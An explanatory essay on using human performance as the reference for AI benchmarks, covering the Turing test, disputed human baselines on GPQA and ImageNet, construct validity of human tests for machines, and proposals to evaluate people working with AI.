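# Human performance as the yardstick for AI benchmarks, and how to measure beyond it

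## How human performance came to set the scale

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It has a fixed set of questions or tasks (called items), a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a rule that turns the results into a score. In CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark from 2009, each item is a small photograph of something from one of ten classes, such as frogs, ships or trucks. The system names the class, and its score is the percentage of photographs it gets right. Hardly anyone needs a machine that sorts photographs into those ten classes, but *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that benchmarks are proxies: researchers cannot test a system on everything it will meet in use, so they test it on a sample and hope that success there carries over.

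To judge whether 90% on CIFAR-10 is impressive, one has to know who or what else scores 90%, and the usual comparison is with people. Researchers give the items to a particular group of people, and that group's score becomes the human baseline, which appears on progress charts as a flat line. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) includes a typical chart, which plots accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2012 to 2018 with a dashed horizontal line labelled "Human Level". José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who has worked on measuring intelligence since the 1990s, notes that some of these lines come from a single expert and others from a sample of people, a difference the chart doesn't show.

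Reporting human performance is now part of good practice for benchmarks. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark quality, gives 15 points to a benchmark that reports human performance and explains how the figure was obtained, 10 points to one that reports the figure without explaining it, and none to one that omits it without giving a reason. It waives the criterion only for tasks that humans cannot do at all. Kulveit (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, finds that human performance is the main yardstick in language tests such as GLUE and MMLU and in the games of Go and StarCraft.

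### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, twenty at each of five levels of difficulty. Difficulty is a number that says how hard an item is, whatever the source of the number. A group of people and three AI systems take the test, with these numbers of correct answers:

| | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 68% |
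| System A | 20 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 52% |
| System B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 96% |
| System C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 96% |

The human baseline is 68%. Converting each row to success rates and plotting them against item difficulty gives a characteristic curve. System A's success rates are 100%, 90%, 50%, 20% and 0% as difficulty increases. Ability is measured on the same scale as difficulty, usually as the difficulty at which the test-taker succeeds half the time, so System A has an ability of 3 and this group of people has an ability of 4.

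Systems B and C have the same score, and the small differences between their rows could easily be luck. The benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. Both have an ability above 5, but the benchmark has no items that difficult, so neither curve falls to one half. The two systems may be equally good, or one may be far better.

The score also depends on which items are in the test. Replacing the twenty hardest items with twenty more of the easiest kind raises System A's score from 52% to 72% and the human baseline from 68% to 85%, though their abilities are still 3 and 4. Difficulty 4 is just the point past which this group of people fails more often than not, but a dashed line on a chart makes it look as if something special happens to the items there.

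The hard part, which the example skips, is where the numbers 1 to 5 come from.

### From the imitation game to "human-level" machines

People were measuring machines against humans before AI benchmarks existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a question about a game. In the game, an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

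Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. A man who tried to pass for a machine would, after all, be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play the game well. That reply covers only machines that pass. A machine that fails may be stupid or may only be unlike us, and a machine that is better than people at something has to hide it to pass as human. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

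Later writers turned the game into a test, dropped the man and the woman, and had the machine pretend to be a person of either sex. The phrase "Turing test" is now also used for behavioural tests of mind, thought or intelligence more generally, according to *The Turing Test* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hernández-Orallo repeats an old complaint that the test measures humanity rather than intelligence. He adds that such an open-ended conversation is a poor way to measure even humanity.

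The idea of "human-level machine intelligence" rests on similar assumptions. Hernández-Orallo quotes two definitions. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it means that a machine can carry out human professions "at least as well as a typical human"; for the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, it means that a machine can match people in every, or nearly every, sphere of intellectual activity. These may not set the same standard. A typical human can't do most professions, so Bostrom presumably means the typical member of each profession, who is a different person each time. Hernández-Orallo reads both definitions as assuming a single scale with humans at the top, as far as anyone knows today. The terms "superhuman" and "superintelligence" assume the same scale but extend it above humans.

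We can compare AI with people without putting both on a single scale. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho says that asking whether an AI is smarter than we are is silly, since intelligence has many dimensions and any system is one dot among them. In the same article, Michael Littman, also a computer scientist, points out that the best software meets or exceeds people on many objective measures. Both can be right. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but problems arise when someone tries to combine arithmetic with every other ability into one number.

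In 2000, for the fiftieth anniversary of Turing's paper, Hernández-Orallo argued for leaving the imitation game behind. He wanted tests with five properties:

- non-Boolean, so that the result comes in degrees and not as a pass or a fail;
- factorial, with several capabilities in place of one lump;
- non-anthropocentric, which means that humans are not the reference;
- computational, in that intelligence counts as some kind of information processing;
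- meaningful, so that we know what we are measuring.

Ordinary benchmarks have the first property, since a percentage comes in degrees. They lack the third wherever somebody draws a dashed line, and it is doubtful that most of them have the fifth. To get all five, Hernández-Orallo built test items from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Twenty years later he conceded that such tests had seen very limited practical use. *The Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) describes how the field mostly judged systems by their performance on particular tasks, and devised harder tasks as systems specialised for the old ones. He asked there whether the harder tasks demand more intelligence, which is a fair question to ask of any replacement.

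### The critique of 2020

By 2020, researchers routinely replaced benchmarks once systems reached human performance, moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, from the language benchmark GLUE to SuperGLUE, and from StarCraft to StarCraft II. Hernández-Orallo calls this "challenge-solve-and-replace", a term he takes from the linguist David Schlangen, and attributes it to "using human intelligence as a yardstick, limiting our vision beyond these benchmarks".

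The routine has since sped up. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, lists fourteen tests as "legacy", including Humanity's Last Exam. In March 2026, the foundation ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions and that people can solve in full. The record rose from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the harness (the software that connects a model to the games) that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With the second harness, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

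Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness. The common harness seems right for ranking models against each other, but it is less clearly right for comparing them with people, because human players also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. On 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, reported a perfect score, which raises the same question of how much the harness contributed. Two days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)aired a similar concern about measurement in a capability update from the evaluation group METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title goes on to warn that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

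Is the human yardstick really to blame? Only in part, I think one has to say on the evidence above.

 

Any finite test runs out once systems master its hardest items, and Systems B and C would have saturated the invented benchmark even if no person had ever taken it. Other benchmarks need replacing because systems reach high scores through shortcuts. The Decoder raises a related doubt about Opus 5, which improved far less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Using human performance as the yardstick determines the level at which a test runs out. When benchmark designers choose items that people can answer, and check them with people, the hardest items lie close to what people can do, so successive benchmarks saturate at around the same level.

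The critique contains three separate complaints, and a benchmark can be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

One problem is that the human reference is ill-defined. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the "human performance" baseline for ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, consists of a single graduate student's annotations. The comparison also depends on the choice of test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts language models that scored around 90% on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, by late 2024 with reports that the best agents reach only 50–70% of human performance. A system can also match human scores without having the same skills. In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019), researchers changed the brightness of the picture for a network that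 played the video game Breakout at "human level". Its play got dramatically worse, whereas such changes do not affect people. They called "human-level performance" meaningless as usually reported, but would keep the term for benchmarks that test learning from few examples and transfer to new conditions.

Even when the human reference is perfectly defined, the scale may not measure performance above it. If people wrote the answer key for a set of photographs, 100% means full agreement with those people, and a system that saw better than they did would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* credits fixed metrics with eliminating the ambiguity of human judgment, but here the answer key itself is a record of human judgment. Not every task has this problem, and Hernández-Orallo distinguishes four cases by what lies above human performance. For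 some of these cases, *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) suggests anchoring the scale in a theoretical limit on what any system could achieve, then placing human performance on it as a statistical distribution. The paper concedes that such limits are often impossible to work out for AI that learns from data.

The remaining complaint is that the tasks themselves come from human life, which a better scale does not change. In translation, a person usually wrote the original, and a good translation has the same effect on its readers as the original has on its own, so without people there would be nothing to measure. Brain cancer diagnosis is different because whether a patient develops cancer within five years does not depend on any doctor's opinion, and a system could keep improving well past the best doctors. But the task still exists because people get cancer. People also have to write the test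 items and check the answers, and Hernández-Orallo calls the failure to account for this effort the "cognitive-judge problem".

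## Whose performance counts as "human level", and what the comparison is for

To check a claim that a system is "at human level", a reader needs to know which people took the test, under what conditions, on which items, and which statistic summarizes their results. Changing any of these can move the human baseline from below a machine's score to above it. GPQA, a science exam, is a good example because its human baselines are so far apart.

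### One exam and its several human baselines

GPQA consists of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever non-expert should fail even with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Random guessing gets 25%. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after a correction for errors they identified in retrospect.

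Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 harder questions. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1, with one attempt per question.

| Human baseline | GPT-4 (39%) | GPT-4o (50.6%) | o1 (77.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts, 34% | above | above | above |
| Experts, 65% | below | below | above |
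| Experts after correction, 74% | below | below | above |

GPT-4o was therefore above or below human level depending on which humans it was compared with. Whether a model with 70% would beat the experts depends on whether one accepts the correction, and a fair comparison would review the model's slips in the same way.

The human scores in the table come from all 448 questions, but the model scores come from only the 198 in Diamond. Diamond consists of questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way raises the experts' score on Diamond above 65% and lowers the non-experts' score below 34%, regardless of what either group knows. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* nevertheless lists 65% and 34% as the scores on Diamond. OpenAI avoided the mismatch by recruiting people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 scored higher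 than they did. The company added that this does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

The 65% is also a combined score from experts who each answered questions in their own field, whereas a model answers all of them. A physicist who sat the whole exam would be an expert in one subject and a skilled non-expert in the other two. If the subjects had equal shares of the questions, their expected score would be about (65 + 34 + 34) / 3, or 44%. On that rough estimate, GPT-4o had already outscored the typical individual scientist before o1 outscored the experts' combined result. Models' scores also vary by subject; o1 got 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry.

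A group's performance can also be measured by a vote instead of an average. If three experts who each score 65% voted on every question, and their mistakes were independent, at least two of them would be right about 72% of the time (0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35). Real experts tend to miss the same questions, so the gain would be smaller. Developers also use voting with models. GPT-4o's score rises from 50.6% to 56.1% when they take its most common answer from 64 attempts.

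Test conditions can matter more than any of this. OpenAI's announcement placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. That rank corresponds to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem. With a single attempt at each problem, it averaged 11.1. OpenAI also entered a related model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the contestants' limits of ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. It got 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem it got 362, above the gold-medal threshold, but that score doesn't show how it would have placed under the contestants' limits.

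On GPQA, the choice of which humans to compare against no longer affects whether AI counts as human level. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The choice matters most when a system scores between the weakest and the strongest people.

### Two annotators and a 5.1% error rate

GPQA's baselines at least come from many people, while the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet comes from a single annotator. An ImageNet test-taker picks five of 1,000 labels for each image, and the answer counts as wrong only if none of the five matches the answer key.

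*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports results for two people. One labelled 1,500 images and got 5.1% of them wrong, which is the result the field remembered. The other labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, had an error of 6.8% on the first person's images and 5.8% on the second person's, so it did worse than the first person but made about half as many errors as the second.

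Kaiming He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), to their knowledge the first published case of a machine surpassing humans on this challenge. If the second annotator had been the standard, machines would have surpassed it in 2013, when Clarifai entered systems with errors of 11.2% and 11.7%. The 5.1% human error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about one percentage point either way. The 2015 lead of 0.16 points would therefore have meant little even if that one annotator had represented everyone.

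Unlike an ordinary viewer, the annotator had practised on other ImageNet pictures to learn which labels existed, and used a special interface that showed 13 example images beside each label. Even so, many of the human errors came from not knowing that a label was available, or from failing to tell apart closely related things in a set with 120 kinds of dog. Most people can see that a komondor is a dog without knowing that it is a komondor. Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that their system, which got 49% of the letter openers wrong, still failed on images people find easy.

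A later comparison shows that whether models outperform humans can depend on the mix of items in the benchmark. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) uses 1,000 images and accepts more than one label when more than one is correct. Its human reference is the best labeller from an earlier study by Shankar and colleagues, a harder standard than the average labeller. That person scored 97.4% overall, 95.4% on plants and animals, and 99.0% on objects. Two models scored higher overall, but the labeller stayed slightly ahead on objects. If ImageNet had contained fewer animals, the labeller might have scored higher than the models overall.

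The number is still cited without this context. The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human" and credits a later network, ResNet, with being the first to beat it.

### Answer keys that people disagree with

Some benchmarks have no human baseline, although their designers present them as tests of human-like thinking. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) collected the missing data for nine of them, on subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. They drew 30 items from each benchmark and recruited 117 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants gave 2,685 responses, or about ten per item. They rated each option on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of picking one answer, and used a second slider to show how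 confident they were.

On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions (88%) and lowest on a task about whether a remark is supportive (45%). One item in that task reads "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is that the remark is unsupportive, but participants gave it a mean rating of 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness. Ying and colleagues describe the 45% as below a chance level of 50%. This seems to be a mistake, because the task has three possible answers, so random guessing would match the official answer about 33% of the time.

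The sliders also showed disagreement that a majority vote would hide. On some items, such as the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one", which the key labels ironic, people gathered at both ends of the scale and were confident in their answers. An average of their ratings would represent neither group. If a model matched the key on 80% of the dark-humour items, it would beat the human figure of 73% merely by agreeing more often with the person who wrote the key.

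Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so their 69.7% figure can't be applied to physics exams. They are also concerned with "human-like" systems, which respond as people do, including with errors and doubts. A system that proves theorems by methods no mathematician would use may be human-level without being human-like. For tests of likeness, they recommend that designers take labels from a robust sample of people, compare models with the full range of human answers, and record each person's degrees of belief and doubt. They also recommend basing tasks on an explicit theory of the ability being tested and making them resemble situations people really meet. A test that follows all five recommendations may still be valid for people but not for machines.

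Their own sample is limited because, as they acknowledge, crowdsourcing sites introduce biases. People who answer online surveys for 15 dollars an hour are a better sample than one annotator, but they don't represent humanity. Some researchers try to calibrate scores to the world population instead.

Better reporting would solve part of the problem with little extra work. Wei, Paskov and colleagues made the general case in a 2025 workshop paper, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, turns such demands into a checklist. Under this standard, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the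 model's. Those without one should explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard, and found that developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few appeared in none of the reports.

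### Reasons to keep a human reference

Comparisons with human performance can go wrong in many ways, but they are still worth making because they provide information that nothing else does.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test in which staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. That score alone could mean that the models are weak or that the puzzle is badly posed. Light experiments suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour, so a badly posed puzzle is unlikely. For this purpose it hardly matters whether the people are representative, because a few successes are enough to show that the task can be done.

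An employer deciding whether software can take over a job needs a different sample, the people who do that job now, with their usual tools and deadlines. Neither the average adult nor the world's best specialist is much use here. The statistic may change as well, because in many jobs a rare disastrous mistake does more harm than a loss of a few points in average quality. Epoch AI suggests using settings in which people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the contestants. That settles the conditions and the marking, but "human level" there means the level of the contestants, who are among the best young mathematicians in the world.

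Another reason risk thresholds depend on people is that the danger of a capability depends on who already has it. A system that explains what any biology student knows adds little danger, but one that supplies skills found in only a few laboratories could add a great deal. Comparing the system with specialists helps show how rare the skill is, and comparing novices with and without AI helps show how much the system improves their work. A threshold set at "expert level" without further details has the same ambiguities as GPQA's two expert scores, 65% and 74%.

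In policy and public debate, the human comparison only needs to give people a first idea of how good a score is. Legislators and newspaper readers don't have a feel for what 77.3% on GPQA Diamond means, but they know roughly what a person with a PhD can do. The drawback is that people can easily repeat "better than PhDs" without OpenAI's caveat about what that means.

In all these uses the human score is a reference point, and developers don't have to treat it as an endpoint. Epoch AI says that for optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, a benchmark can have a human baseline and remain useful after a system passes it.

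### Testing people and systems together

Kulveit and colleagues object to treating human performance as a finishing line. They write that researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline, and they call this the "Replacement Paradigm". They argue from economics that technologies that complement workers tend to raise productivity, create new tasks and support wages, while technologies that substitute for workers can push people out of work and depress their pay. Since benchmarks steer what researchers build, in their view, rewarding the development of systems that beat people working alone will lead to systems that replace people.

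The argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to products. Competitions such as ImageNet's clearly did direct research effort, but that doesn't show that a human baseline makes developers favour products that replace people over products that complement them. Kulveit and colleagues note that economic models seldom examine how leaderboards and benchmark design affect the direction of technology. Companies also have a commercial reason to sell automation, whether or not benchmarks include a human baseline. The worry about neglected abilities has better support. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising an AI's own accuracy, which a test of the AI alone would have recorded as an improvement, could make the human–AI team perform worse because people struggled to predict the more complex model.

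They propose measuring what people achieve with AI. They would keep cheap standalone benchmarks for basic screening, use simulated human partners for quick rounds of development, and save tests with real participants for systems close to release. Their suggested first study would give software developers real issues from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, the AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how many issues each arrangement resolves, how good the code is and how long it takes. They would also check whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and whether they later solve new problems better or worse without help.

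Suppose people alone resolve 40 issues out of 100, the AI alone resolves 60, and the team resolves 70. The AI adds 30 issues to what people can do, and people still add 10 to what the AI can do. Comparing only 40 with 60 would miss both facts, and by the usual convention the result would be that the AI outperforms people. Now suppose a later system resolves 95 alone and 93 with a human partner. Comparing these scores shows that the human has become a slight hindrance, but it doesn't show how much harder the issues could get before the new system failed.

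The proposal would still need a human baseline, because the person-alone condition is one, and the same questions about sampling apply to it. There may even be more of them, since participants also differ in their skill at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this skill a particularly important confounding factor and want researchers to learn to measure it first. They also cite an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work, in which feedback from a language model brought non-experts closer to expert quality, while letting the model write the main content made experts' results worse. A single figure for "human plus AI" would average over such differences, just as a single figure for "human" does. Simulated partners are cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that they probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias, and would not let them replace real participants.

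For some risks, the right thing to test is a person working with an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues point out that evaluations of whether AI could help someone build a bioweapon already do this, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. A system that acts without supervision should be tested alone, because no human partner is there to improve or spoil the result. They concede that self-driving cars absolutely need standalone tests, even though the cars share the road with human drivers and are overseen by human regulators.

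## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines

A vocabulary test is a fair guide to how well someone reads, because people learn many words by reading. A dictionary file with a search function would get full marks on the same test, although it can't read. Both scores would be correct, but only the person's would be good evidence of reading ability.

Construct validity is the evidence that a test measures the ability it is named after. A construct is something psychologists infer but can't observe directly, such as intelligence or open-mindedness. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) adopts a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.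 Reading ability plays no part in a dictionary file's score on a vocabulary test, so the test is invalid as a measure of reading in dictionary files, however well it works for people.

### The argument against human tests

The case against giving machines human tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Test designers validate a test on people.
2. The validation rests on regularities of human minds.
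3. Machines need not share those regularities.
4. So the same score need not mean the same ability.

Designers of a personality test choose traits to measure, write items, and give them to a sample of the people the test is for. They then check which items vary together and revise the ones that don't fit the expected pattern. In the example that Sühr and colleagues use, the sample is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

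For the second premise, we need the model that designers fit to the answers. In its simplest form it is

X = α + λξ + ε

where X is the score on one item, ξ is the person's level of the trait, α is a baseline, and ε is noise. The number λ, called the factor loading, is how strongly the trait shows up in answers to that item. Designers estimate α and λ from people's answers. If λ is different in another group, the same answers imply something different about the trait.

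Measurement invariance requires that test-takers with the same level of the trait being measured (ξ) have the same distribution of answers (X), whichever group they belong to: F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ). An arithmetic problem in difficult English violates it, because two pupils who are equally good at arithmetic will perform differently if one reads English badly. Without invariance, the test cannot validly compare the trait between groups.

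To test the third premise, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. In one item, meant to measure open-mindedness, respondents say whether they are inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% (0.60²) of the variance in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it accounted for only about 6%.

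This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human loading comes from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loading comes from random variation in one model's answers. Its answers to 18 of the 60 items didn't vary at all. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the variation would mostly come from mood and boredom, and it probably wouldn't reproduce the human loadings either. A fairer test would use several hundred different models. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and list choosing a representative sample of models as an open problem. One leaderboard has about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

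Personality is also a convenient example for their side, because a model may describe itself as inventive without being so. If a model solves an equation, it has solved it regardless of its internal process, so for tests with right answers, the doubt is about what else we can infer from the score.

### A student program that passed IQ tests

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take a proper IQ test, starting with Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that a program had already done so in 2003. A third-year undergraduate had written it in a quarter of a semester's work. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it looked for standard patterns in number series, such as 7, 10, 13, 16, and for letters to complete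 words. For question formats it couldn't handle, its makers credited it with the score expected from guessing. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some tests.

This is better evidence for the third premise than the personality questionnaire. People who are good at completing number series are usually good at many other mental tasks, which is why IQ tests include number series. The program was good at number series and almost nothing else. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers who know what kinds of task a test contains can work out a general solution themselves and write it into the program. This objection applies less directly to language models, because they don't work from rules that someone wrote for each kind of item. However, their training data may contain the test questions, which creates a similar problem.

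Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also raise a problem that doesn't depend on cheating. Psychologists usually call an item difficult if few people solve it, but there is no standard population of machines to count, and anyone can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. The common factor *g* has the same problem, because psychologists derive it from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Computers are good at arithmetic, which is only weakly related to *g* in people, and at completing series, which is strongly related to it. So an item's relation to *g* in people doesn't tell us whether it will be hard for machines.

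One could keep only the IQ items that machines fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare the result to a CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines and has to change as machines improve, but nobody considers it an intelligence test. They still thought some IQ tests were much better than anything AI researchers had devised, which may explain the "yet" in their title. They wanted tests that work for any test-taker, based on algorithmic information theory like Hernández-Orallo's earlier ones. But the student program had also scored slightly better than people on one of those earlier tests.

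### Giving up intelligence as the yardstick

Another response is to stop claiming that a test measures a hidden trait. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, find three assumptions behind the use of intelligence as a yardstick:

- generality, that we want systems that do many tasks well;
- stability, that there is a fixed set of tasks worth mastering;
- realism, that intelligence is a real property which explains success on those tasks.

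They keep generality and drop the other two. They formally define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, without reference to any trait.

The data come from charts that compare models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their results on three practical tests, including one of coding, and on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Models that do better on the puzzles don't always do better elsewhere. This is a good reason not to choose a model by its puzzle score, but it is weak evidence about intelligence. LMArena voters may reward a pleasant tone or a tidy layout, and a test of reasoning could be valid without predicting either.

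Dhar and colleagues add that the average isn't enough, since one system may fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest. They therefore also measure how a system's success is spread over difficulty, and give a second definition of generality, 1/S, where S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh. Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success. As printed, the formula can give a more capable system a lower generality. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing beyond has S² = 3³/12 = 2.25 and a generality of 0.67, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 6 and nothing beyond has S² = 18 and a generality of 0.24.

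That formula may be fixable. The larger problem is that someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks and say where their difficulties come from. And when we use results on a sample of tasks to predict results on others, we need evidence that the prediction works for machines. Dropping the word "intelligence" avoids a dispute about what the trait is, but most of the validity question remains open.

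### The preprint that claims a "category error"

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) calls it a category error to apply human intelligence theory to language models. The study gave models questions on four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities. A script marked each answer right only if it exactly matched the expected one, and a language model then judged whether the answer was correct in substance. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.175, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

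But this correlation compares two ways of marking the same answers. The study uses human data only in the norms that convert scores into IQs. A person who wrote "The capital of France is Paris" would also lose the mark if the script accepted only "Paris".

The results also contradict each other. The abstract gives exact-match accuracy on factual knowledge first as near zero and then as 100% for every model. The results table gives 100%, for answers that the judge scored at between 25% and 62%. A fault in the script would easily explain this. Reddy instead calculates a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ that eight models would all get perfect marks by luck, and takes this as a refutation of human frameworks. On abstract reasoning problems, where the script seems to have worked, its marks and the judge's correlate at 0.685.

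The IQ scores are no more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest, 121.4, but the judge gave Claude Opus 4.1, with 115.0, higher marks on all four abilities. Reddy's numbers don't show that human intelligence theory is wrong for language models, though it may well be.

### Do people and machines find the same items hard?

Researchers usually find that test items that are hard for people are also harder for machines than the other items. This would not be so if machines shared none of the regularities of human minds.

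In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical text edits, each worded in 15 ways. They mostly measured difficulty by simple features, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert these features into a score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of average people that participants expected to fail the task.

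Models became less accurate as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. Yet the models were not reliable even on the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but gets 3913 + 92 wrong. The models are now old, and the study left out systems that use tools or elaborate reasoning.

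Tests on newer models show less uniform agreement. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) provides the clearest recent result, using 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who solved it. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved.

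*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), which tested predictions about moving objects in videos, reports a correlation of only 0.38. On the clips that most people got wrong, people scored 31% and the video model V-JEPA2 scored 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Something in those clips misled people. It didn't mislead the model in the same way, but the model couldn't predict the outcome either.

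Expert ratings of difficulty give mixed results too. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions and found a rank correlation of −0.52 between rated difficulty and accuracy, meaning that models tended to do worse on questions rated harder. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), however, human measures of difficulty had little or no relation to difficulty for models on most datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, some correlations between the two were even negative. Part of this disagreement may arise because difficulty ratings don't always match how often people answer correctly.

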